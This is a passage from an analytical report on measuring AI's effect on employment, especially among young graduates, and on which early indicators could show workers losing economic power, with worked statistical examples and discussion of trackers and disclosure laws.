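The result also depends on the baseline years. If AI had been reducing graduate hiring gradually since 2023, the baseline would already include part of its effect. Using 2022 alone avoids this and gives a rise of one point, but 2022 was an unusually good year to look for work. The Census Bureau also slightly alters ages in the public data to protect people's identities. According to ThePrint, this distorts employment figures more for people in their early twenties than for those aged 25 to 29.

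Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement*, asked the same question about workers of all ages. In their estimate, the unemployment gap between more and less exposed occupations widened by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.58. They also worked out how much job loss two comparisons of employment could rule out:

1. American workers spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026.
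2. They reported saving about 0.36 hours for each hour of use.
3. If employers had turned all of that saving into lower employment, employment would have fallen by about 0.36% for every 1% of working hours spent with AI.
4. In the more precise of the two comparisons, the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.39%.

The data are therefore consistent even with the extreme case, in which every hour saved is an hour of employment lost. The calculation assumes that AI use is proportional to measured exposure and that employment responds the same way in every occupation. It shows that a finding of "no significant effect" is compatible with quite a large effect, though not that such losses happened.

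### Young people without degrees

In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, Ozimek and Goldschlag show that unemployment rates are a misleading way to compare young graduates with young people without degrees. The rate has risen more for graduates, as would be expected if AI were mainly replacing junior analysts and programmers, but many young non-graduates have stopped looking for work and so are not counted as unemployed.

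Among all 22- to 25-year-olds, the share with a job had fallen for both graduates and non-graduates, and slightly more for non-graduates. Leaving out students hardly changed the trends, but made non-graduates look a little worse.

The same problem affects longer comparisons. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* reports that between 2006 and 2025 the participation rate among 22- to 27-year-olds fell by 2.6 points for non-graduates but only 0.8 for graduates. In June 2025, unemployment was 7% for non-graduates and 4.6% for graduates. If 80% of the non-graduates and 90% of the graduates were in the labour force, counting everyone who had left since 2006 as unemployed would raise these rates to 9.9% and 5.4%, and widen the gap from 2.4 points to 4.5. This is an upper limit, since some of those who left were studying or caring for children.

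AI could be replacing some non-graduates directly, for instance in call centres and data entry. Ozimek and Goldschlag calculate that these two occupations employed only 2.9% of young workers between 2018 and 2021. If AI had eliminated a third of those jobs, young people's employment would have fallen by about 1%.

A graduate who can't find a graduate job can take a shop job that would otherwise have gone to someone without a degree, but that person can't take a graduate job instead. Non-graduates could therefore lose more employment than graduates even if AI eliminated only graduate jobs. Fairlie and Wu's comparison with young non-graduates would also fail to show this, because the harm would have spread to the comparison group.

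If the objection is right, underemployment among graduates should rise as they take jobs that don't require a degree. So far the rise is too small to explain much. If there are two young non-graduates for every young graduate, a one-percentage-point increase in graduate underemployment could push at most about 0.5% of non-graduates out of work.

The Economic Policy Institute's simpler explanation is that employers in nearly all industries are hiring less and existing workers are staying in their jobs. That hurts anyone who needs a first job, with or without a degree. The institute also notes that the information sector, which many consider highly exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most programmers and analysts work in other sectors. But a general hiring slowdown fits the similar trends for graduates and non-graduates better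 than AI alone does.

Remote work may also contribute to graduates' difficulty finding jobs. LAist's *Remote work — not AI — has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* reports on New York Fed research that attributes much of the difficulty to remote work. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work. Many of these occupations are also exposed to AI, which makes this result hard to interpret, as it does in studies of hiring.

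### Who counts as a graduate

More young people earn degrees than in the 1990s, so the average graduate today differs from the average graduate then. Martha Gimbel, who studies AI and employment at the Yale Budget Lab, told Money that this is a reason to expect graduates' outcomes to look different.

Suppose that 30 of 100 young workers are graduates with 4% unemployment and the other 70 have 8%. Ten of the non-graduates, each with a 7% chance of being unemployed, then earn degrees, and their chance stays the same. The unemployment rate rises from 4% to 4.8% among graduates and from 8% to 8.2% among non-graduates, while the overall rate stays at 6.8%. This is an example of the Will Rogers phenomenon, and it shows that unemployment can rise in both groups without anyone becoming more likely to be unemployed.

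The rising share of graduates among young workers can't explain Ozimek and Goldschlag's finding that young people as a whole were falling behind other workers, because moving people between graduates and non-graduates leaves the total for the age group unchanged. It also can't explain much of the recent rise in graduate unemployment. If graduates went from 35% to 36% of young workers in three years, and the additional graduates had 10% unemployment compared with 5% for the rest, the graduate rate would rise by only 0.14 points. Over thirty years the effect could be much larger.

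Graduates and non-graduates of the same age also differ in how long they have been out of education. Berger notes in *Measuring Grad Unemployment Properly* that 22-year-old graduates had higher unemployment than other 22-year-olds even in 2018–19 and 2022–23, when the labour market was exceptionally strong. Many of the graduates had only just started looking for work, while most of the others had left school years earlier. Comparing people of the same age is therefore unfair to graduates at 22 but becomes fairer at older ages.

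The mix of majors also affects the graduate unemployment rate. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* reports that computer science graduates now have one of the highest unemployment rates of any major, alongside anthropology and art history. Suppose that computer science grows from 5% to 10% of graduates while its unemployment rate rises from 3% to 7%, and the rate in all other fields stays at 5%. Total graduate unemployment rises from 4.9% to 5.2%. With the old rates, the growth of computer science lowers the total by 0.1 points, because its unemployment rate was below that of other fields. With the new rates, it raises the total by 0.1 points. With midpoint weights, the composition effect is zero, and the whole increase is attributed to the higher unemployment rate among computer science graduates.

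Students may also choose another subject because they expect AI to do the work, and the mix of fields may then be partly a result of AI. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, avoid this problem by fixing each major's exposure in advance, using the average exposure score of the occupations its graduates entered before AI spread. Later changes in students' choices can't alter a major's score, though they can still change what kind of student takes the major.

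### Fewer short spells of unemployment

The median time jobseekers have been out of work can rise simply because short spells of unemployment have become rarer, as Berger argued about the November figures for all unemployed people. People who think graduates are struggling often cite time out of work as evidence.

Suppose nine people have been unemployed for 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 16, 24, 35 and 50 weeks. The median is 11 weeks. If the first two find jobs, the median rises to 16 weeks, although nobody's search has become longer.

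Berger sees the steady number of people unemployed for 15 weeks or longer as part of a slow improvement. But if fewer people become unemployed, or more find work quickly, fewer will reach their fifteenth week, and the long-term group should shrink after a few months. If it stays the same size, people must be leaving it more slowly. So those who have already searched for months may be worse off even if the typical jobseeker is better off.

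The median duration of unemployment can fall even when graduates are having more trouble finding work. Each June, a large group of graduates starts searching, and their short spells lower the median just as unemployment peaks. If AI made their search harder, the first sign would be more short spells and a lower median. Researchers could learn more by following the graduates who were searching in June and counting how many had found work by September, and in what kind of job. The household survey makes this possible because it interviews people for four months in a row, but only for a small sample.

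### The first measure to respond

If AI closed entry-level jobs, underemployment measured by training would probably rise before underemployment measured by hours. A graduate who can't find work as an analyst can take a full-time job in a shop, whereas involuntary part-time work rises mainly when employers cut the hours of existing staff. Monthly figures for part-time work are also erratic. In October 2026 they worsened while the unemployment rate fell slightly.

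Unemployment could rise even earlier, since most graduates search for a while before they accept jobs that don't require a degree. But that rise would fade as they took those jobs, while underemployment would last as long as they stayed in them.

The New York Fed's rate would respond slowly at first because it covers graduates across six years of age. In the first table, underemployment rises by 5.3 points if all five people take other jobs. If that increase occurred only among the newest graduates, and they made up a sixth of the group, the published rate would rise by about 0.9 points in the first year. The rate has risen by one point since the first quarter of 2026, but generally weak hiring, a larger supply of graduates or sampling error could each produce a change of that size.

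Comparing majors would rule out some other explanations for a rise in graduate underemployment. A general slowdown in hiring should raise underemployment among both nursing and computer science graduates, while AI should raise it more among computer science graduates. The end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring would also affect computer science graduates more, so the comparison needs several majors that are exposed to AI but lead to different industries, such as accounting, journalism and translation.

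## Indicators that could show disempowerment early

As is typical of figures in the dispute over AI and work, graduate underemployment can rise for several reasons, even after an analyst corrects for changes in composition. An indicator would be more useful if both sides agreed on what a result would mean before they saw it.

### Five tests for an indicator

1. It moves before the totals do. The national unemployment rate fails this test, because large job losses in a single occupation barely change it.
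2. Its direction means the same thing on both readings. Average pay in exposed occupations fails, because it can rise when employers want more workers or when they stop hiring juniors.
3. A change of mix can't produce it. The participation rate fails unless analysts hold the age mix fixed.
4. Researchers can measure it precisely enough to detect a change that matters. Monthly unemployment among young people in one occupation fails, because the household survey reaches too few of them.
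5. Researchers fix its threshold in advance. Suppose an analyst checks a series every month at the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 10% significance level and treats any significant fall as a warning. Even if nothing changes, there is a 46% chance of at least one false warning within a year.

The Stanford study measures employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations. This indicator does well on the first test and, with payroll records, on the fourth. It does badly on the second, since someone who holds the continuity reading can attribute a fall to interest rates or remote work. The two sides also haven't agreed on how large the gap must be to count as an effect of AI.

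### Can one indicator be both early and unambiguous?

There is a fairly simple argument that it can't.

1. An indicator is early only if it responds while AI's effect is still confined to a small group or to one kind of decision, such as whether to fill a vacancy.
2. Employers make such decisions for many reasons. Weak sales, higher interest rates or a cheaper contractor abroad can also lead a firm to leave a post empty.
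3. The indicator therefore moves in the same direction for several causes, and its value alone can't show which one was at work.
4. To tell the causes apart, an analyst needs further facts, such as which firms adopted AI, when they did so and whether the work went abroad.
5. So no single indicator is both early and unambiguous.

The automated share of tasks is an exception to the second premise. It rises only when people hand more work to AI, so the cause of a rise is clear, and it can rise long before anyone loses a job. But it is unclear what a rise means for workers, because an employer can use the time saved to do more work or to employ fewer people.

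An experiment could get around the fourth premise. If an insurer gave AI to a random half of its branches and those branches then hired fewer assessors than the others, that comparison alone would provide early evidence and leave little doubt about the cause. But the result would apply only to that insurer, and it wouldn't show whether the people it didn't hire found equally good work elsewhere. The conclusion still holds for national statistics, where the best available evidence is a combination of indicators that causes other than AI are unlikely to produce together.

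### What four causes predict

The table gives the change each cause would produce alone. The hiring figures use fixed occupational weights, the underemployment figures use a fixed mix of majors, and the figures for the automated share use fixed working hours for each task.

| Indicator | AI displacement | Ageing | Offshoring | Downturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level hiring, exposed jobs relative to others | Falls | Steady | Falls where work can move | Falls if exposed industries are hit hardest |
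| Graduate underemployment | Rises most in exposed majors | Steady or falls | Rises in some majors | Rises in most majors |
| Automated share of tasks | Rises | Steady | Steady or falls | Steady at first |
| Pay of new hires in the same job | Usually falls | Steady or rises | Falls | Falls |
| Moves to better jobs, at a given age | Fall in exposed jobs | Steady or rise | Fall where work can move | Fall widely |
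| Labour share within firms | Falls after adoption | Steady or falls slightly less | Falls | Often rises at first |

Pay of new hires is the least informative indicator in the table, because three causes lower it and AI could even raise it if the remaining tasks need more expertise. The labour share usually rises in a downturn because firms' sales fall faster than their payrolls.

Only AI displacement would raise the automated share of tasks while lowering both entry-level hiring and the labour share of income. Ageing alone wouldn't reduce entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI relative to other jobs. Offshoring wouldn't raise the automated share of tasks, and a downturn usually wouldn't lower the labour share at first.

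All three changes have to occur at the same firms, and the change in tasks has to come first. Otherwise, two unrelated causes could produce the same pattern. A bank that sends its accounts department abroad and gives its remaining staff a chatbot would show more automation, fewer junior hires and a lower labour share, even though the chatbot replaced nobody. So researchers would also have to check whether the bank's payments to foreign contractors had risen.

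Combining measures of automation, hiring and labour share takes longer than tracking automation or hiring alone, because task records and payrolls can be monthly but a firm's labour share usually comes from annual accounts. A rise in automation and a fall in hiring at the same firms could serve as a warning, which the labour share would confirm or undermine a year or so later.

A recession would make the effects of AI harder to separate from those of the downturn. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that firms have tended to automate when the economy slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, was stable in expansions, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not return to its earlier level. Across 25 occupations that past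 technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

Treating every job lost in a recession as cyclical would therefore miss much of the damage from automation, while blaming AI for all of them would overstate it. Seeing whether hiring recovers afterwards would help to separate the two causes, but that could take years. The pattern is easier to interpret in 2026, while the economy is growing.

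### Finding and changing jobs

*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), by the Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo, provides evidence on movement between jobs. They assign Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores to people in the household survey, and measure each industry's AI adoption by how often employers ask for AI skills in job adverts.

From late 2022 to May 2026, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points among people from occupations with at least 75% of tasks exposed to AI, and by 0.4 points among people from occupations with less than 50% exposed. Most of the difference came from a lower chance of finding a job, and little from a higher chance of losing one. The chance of switching employers also fell more for the most exposed workers than for other groups.

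Differences in grouping could explain why SIEPR's finding that unemployment rose about equally in the most and least exposed fifths seems to contradict Ahn and Carollo's results. Ahn and Carollo's top group is only 4% of the labour force. The next group is 19%, and its unemployment rate rose by 0.6 percentage points. Combining the top group with enough of the next to make up a fifth of the labour force would give a rise of 0.76 points, almost the same as SIEPR's 0.77.

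At the other end, the result depends on people who are looking for their first job and have no previous occupation. When Ahn and Carollo assign exposure scores to all of them, using people with similar characteristics, the rise in the least exposed group goes from 0.4 to 0.9 points, close to SIEPR's 0.85. (The two studies use different exposure scores, so the close match may be partly luck.)

Ahn and Carollo point out that downturns normally raise unemployment more among less exposed workers. A general slowdown is therefore a poor explanation for why, among people with previous jobs, unemployment rose more for the more exposed. The end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring is a better explanation, because software developers make up a large part of the most exposed group.

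Their pay results are harder to interpret. Before 2023, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with annual pay growth about 0.8 percentage points faster. Afterwards the advantage was about 0.4 points. Both sides can cite this result, since the advantage halved but did not disappear. More of the most exposed workers also reported that their duties had changed while working for the same employer, which could mean that they adapted successfully or that their jobs got worse under the same title.

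Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that these changes have raised the natural rate of unemployment (the rate when the economy is neither overheating nor in a slump) by about 0.2 percentage points. That is roughly the smallest monthly change in national unemployment that counts as significant. They also saw signs in early 2026 that hiring was recovering for highly exposed workers in industries that use AI heavily.

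### How far evidence should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks the displacement and continuity readings are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under displacement ÷ chance of the evidence under continuity)

A fall in entry-level hiring in exposed occupations could be an early indicator of displacement. If a reader starts with a 50% probability of displacement, and expects such a fall with 80% probability under displacement and 40% under continuity, seeing it raises her probability of displacement to 67%. Two other possible indicators are a rise in underemployment among graduates of exposed majors and a fall in moves to better jobs.

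| Evidence | Chance under displacement | Chance under continuity | Probability of displacement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Three, fully independent | 51% | 6% | 89% |
| Three, partly independent | 61% | 17% | 78% |

In the second row, each indicator has the same 80% chance of moving under displacement and 40% chance under continuity, whatever the others do. But a general fall in hiring would affect all three, so once the first has moved, the others are more likely to move too. In the third row, if the first indicator moves, the second has an 85% chance of moving under displacement and a 60% chance under continuity. If both move, the third has a 90% chance under displacement and a 70% chance under continuity. The probability that all three move is therefore 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 61% under displacement and 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 17% under continuity.

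If the first two indicators move and the third doesn't, the reader's estimate of the probability of displacement should end up at 49%, slightly below where it began. The third indicator was very likely to move under displacement, so its failure to move cancels the increase from the other two, which people will overlook if they count only the indicators that support their view.

These probabilities are invented, and people could reasonably choose others. Someone who thinks a fall in entry-level hiring was 70% likely even without AI should raise their estimate only from 50% to 53%. Much of the dispute is about how likely the fall was without AI, so it would help if both sides wrote down their probabilities before the next data came out. They would also have to agree on what counts as a separate indicator, because three studies that apply the same exposure scores to the same hiring slump are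 closer to one indicator than to three.

### How large a survey has to be

Suppose researchers want to detect a 5% fall in the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in exposed occupations, by comparing two separate samples. If they use the Bureau's 10% significance level and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of group members they need in each sample is about

n = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² ÷ f²

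Here f is the size of the fall, 1.64 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a 5% fall, n is about 4,900. If the group makes up 3% of all workers, each sample needs about 163,000 workers.

The household survey is much smaller. Ahn and Carollo's analysis of working hours uses 7.9 million responses collected over more than fourteen years, or roughly 45,000 workers a month. About 1,350 of them would be in the group, enough to detect a fall of 9.5% between two months.

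Pooling a year of data helps less than it seems to, because the survey interviews the same households several times. Twelve monthly samples contain only about three times as many different people as one, or roughly 4,000 group members. Even a comparison of one full year with the next would fall somewhat short. (Some people appear in both years, which makes the comparison more precise, but members of the same household have similar characteristics, which makes it less so.)

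Comparing the group with young people in less exposed occupations adds the sampling error of a second group. If the groups are equally large, researchers need about 9,800 people in each, twice as many as before. The 5% fall is in the number employed, so a cut in hiring that had lasted only a few months would have to be much deeper than 5% to cause it.

Payroll records largely solve the problem of sample size. The Stanford group's ADP sample had 4.6 million workers in November 2022, 7.4% of them aged 22 to 25 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators*, 2026). If 57% of these young workers were in exposed occupations, there were about 194,000 of them, and a random sample of that size could detect a fall of less than 1%. But ADP's clients aren't a random sample, and more data from the same firms won't correct for that.

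### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count includes only announced layoffs, so it misses hiring freezes and jobs that disappear when someone leaves. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, more than twice the monthly average from the count.

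Monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas are extremely erratic. Employers attributed 38,579 planned cuts to AI in May 2026, around 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. This 97% drop doesn't reflect an equivalent decline in AI's ability to replace workers. A few large announcements can account for most of a month's total, and companies may change the reasons they give for cuts.

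The count then jumped again. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. At the end of October the total was still below the 130,531 attributed to market and economic conditions, so November added at least 11,800. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, noted that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI too. If this spread to other industries continues, it would be more informative than the total, because a slump confined to technology firms couldn't explain it.

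AI's share of announced job cuts is subject to a composition effect, because it rises when cuts for other reasons fall. According to Fortune (2026), the share was 4.5% in the first eleven months of 2025 and 21% in the same months of 2026. These shares imply that total cuts fell from about 1.2 million to 680,000. If the number attributed to AI had stayed at its 2025 level of nearly 55,000, the share would still have risen to 8%. The remaining 13 percentage points reflect an increase in the number of cuts attributed to AI, though AI did not necessarily replace more jobs.

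Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Brookings notes that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. A sceptic told Fortune that many companies announcing such cuts only hope AI will cover the work, and mention AI because they think investors want to hear about it.

AI can also lead to layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. Challenger said in April that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. If a company lays off 500 people to pay for data centres, the layoffs result from AI, but the company may still need the work done and rehire when its budget recovers. It has less reason to rehire if software now does the work.

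Surveys of employers can cover hiring as well as layoffs. In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. But equal numbers of firms don't imply equal numbers of jobs. If ten small firms each add two people and ten large ones each cut two hundred, employment falls by 1,980.

### Workers' own reports

The sociologist Jeff Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026 and describes the results in Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. Around 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion they linked to AI.

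Three per cent of all employed Americans would be 4.9 million people, nearly 24 times Goldman's count. Goldman counts only public announcements, which explains part of the difference. Small errors also matter a great deal when few people answer yes. If 2% of those who hadn't lost a job to AI said they had, because they misread the question or guessed wrongly about their employer's motives, they would make up about two thirds of the 3%. Another 3% to 4% of respondents weren't sure.

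The survey also leaves out the people AI could have hurt most. It included only people with jobs, so someone who had lost a job to AI and was still looking couldn't take part. The question also wouldn't identify graduates who were never hired, because they had no job to lose.

Gallup did ask people who were unemployed after a layoff, and in the first quarter of 2026 only 1% of them named AI as the main cause. Gallup's respondents explained the layoff in their own words, whereas Dixon's question mentioned AI and gave an example, which probably prompted more people to think of it. Neither survey can establish the cause, because workers often don't know why their employer chose them.

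Questions about tasks are easier for workers to answer. In July 2026, Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed adults, recruited at random by postal address. One in five said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team had once given to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, at 7.1%. This is a useful early measure, but it doesn't show whether the colleague lost work or moved on to something else.

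### Existing trackers

The Stanford lab's AI Economic Indicators include a Canaries Dashboard, which updates the results for young workers every month. It covers 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations.

The lab sees a gap among beginners and faint signs of a similar gap among workers up to age 34. Someone who was 25 in November 2022 was at most 29 in April 2026, so a gap among people in their early thirties can't be explained by people who weren't hired in their early twenties. If that gap grew, it would suggest that the problem had spread beyond beginners.

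The same project grades twelve national indicators of explosive growth driven by AI. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* sets out the rules for assigning grades, which range from "contradictory" to "strong" evidence. Fixed rules make it harder to change the standard after seeing the data, and using many indicators reduces the influence of any single one.

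But an indicator graded by fixed rules can still be ambiguous. Capital's share of income received one of the two strong grades because it kept rising, but that rise began long before chatbots. An earlier version from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that its indicators are consistent with an AI-driven takeoff but don't prove that one is coming. Some of the indicators also concern a much later stage than early disempowerment, since young people's prospects could worsen for years without explosive growth.

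The Yale Budget Lab measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. Its researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the occupations at greatest risk. In an article for Brookings, they described broad stability over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their measure could detect a large upheaval but would barely change if only beginners were affected. If young people in exposed occupations are 3% of workers and their number falls by 11%, only about 0.3% of all workers have to change occupation to produce the new mix.

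Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) is broader and covers labour supply and demand, pay, the activities within jobs, and how workers and employers find each other. It separates changes in activities within jobs from shifts in the mix of jobs, as a shift-share decomposition does. Goldman's tracker adds figures on adoption. A quarter of US workplaces now use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier.

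### Official and proposed reporting rules

Three states now require employers to disclose AI's role in some layoffs, according to Giella. California's rule, Senate Bill 951, became law on 30 September 2026. Employers there already had to give notice of mass layoffs. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), they must now include information about AI if it "wholly or substantially" caused the job losses by automating or replacing jobs. The law does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

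Such notices will miss most of the changes that an early indicator needs to detect. Firms don't have to file one when they leave vacancies unfilled or make layoffs below the threshold. Employers also have to judge for themselves whether AI was a substantial cause. Those that once exaggerated AI's role to impress investors may play it down in a legal document that unions and reporters will read.

Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job effects to the Department of Labor every quarter, according to Warner's office (2025). These reports would give a more complete count than press releases do, but they would still depend on employers' explanations of job changes.

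*Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI's Impact* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a better idea. In a letter the following March, nine senators asked the Bureau to record the occupations and wages of the people employers hire and of those who leave, which its monthly survey of job openings and turnover doesn't include. Researchers could then follow the number and pay of new hires in exposed occupations, and nobody would have to guess at a cause. The survey would also have to record age to show whether beginners were losing out.

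The senators also proposed adding AI questions to the household survey and a new group of young people to the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows the same individuals for many years. The longitudinal survey could show what happened to people who never got a first job in their field, since payroll records leave them out. But it would be slow, and its sample would probably be too small to study narrow groups of occupations.

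None of these proposals would produce the full combination from the table of predictions. To get it, researchers need to link each firm's date of AI adoption, the tasks it has automated, its hires by age and occupation, its payments to foreign contractors and its labour share. Payrolls, tax records and software logs already contain much of this information, but different companies and agencies hold it, and firms have good reasons to keep parts of it private.

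### Ownership, political influence and dependence on AI

People can lose influence over the economy even if their income stays the same. Suppose a woman's annual wages fall by $20,000 because AI does part of her job, but her shares in AI companies pay her $20,000 more in dividends. Her income is unchanged, but she can no longer bargain by threatening to leave, and she depends on the companies continuing to pay those dividends. Her neighbour, whose wages fell by the same amount but who owns no shares, has $20,000 less income.

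The capital share measures the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, but not how many owners there are or whether they have any say in how companies use AI. A better indicator would be the proportion of households that could replace a given fall in wages with income from property and stocks. A rising capital share would be less worrying if that proportion rose as well.

Political influence is harder to measure. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers. If so, one possible indicator is the share of government revenue from wage taxes. It would fail two of the five tests, because it would fall only after wages had fallen and because an ordinary tax reform could raise or lower it. Another possible indicator is whether strikes still interrupt production. If a strike at a call centre no longer delayed customers, the workers would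 have lost bargaining power even if they all kept their jobs.

Outages could show how much firms depend on AI. When a major AI provider has an outage, researchers could compare output at firms that use the provider's models heavily with output at similar firms that don't, and check whether staff can still do the work themselves. If firms took longer to recover without AI in each outage, they would be losing the ability to do without it. Workers would not necessarily have lost power, since the few who could still do the work might become more valuable.

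There are far fewer statistics on these questions than on jobs. Brookings warns of "streetlamp bias", the tendency to study what existing data cover. Payroll data are plentiful, so researchers know far more about how many young programmers firms employ than about whether employers, governments and companies that sell AI still need to care what those programmers want.
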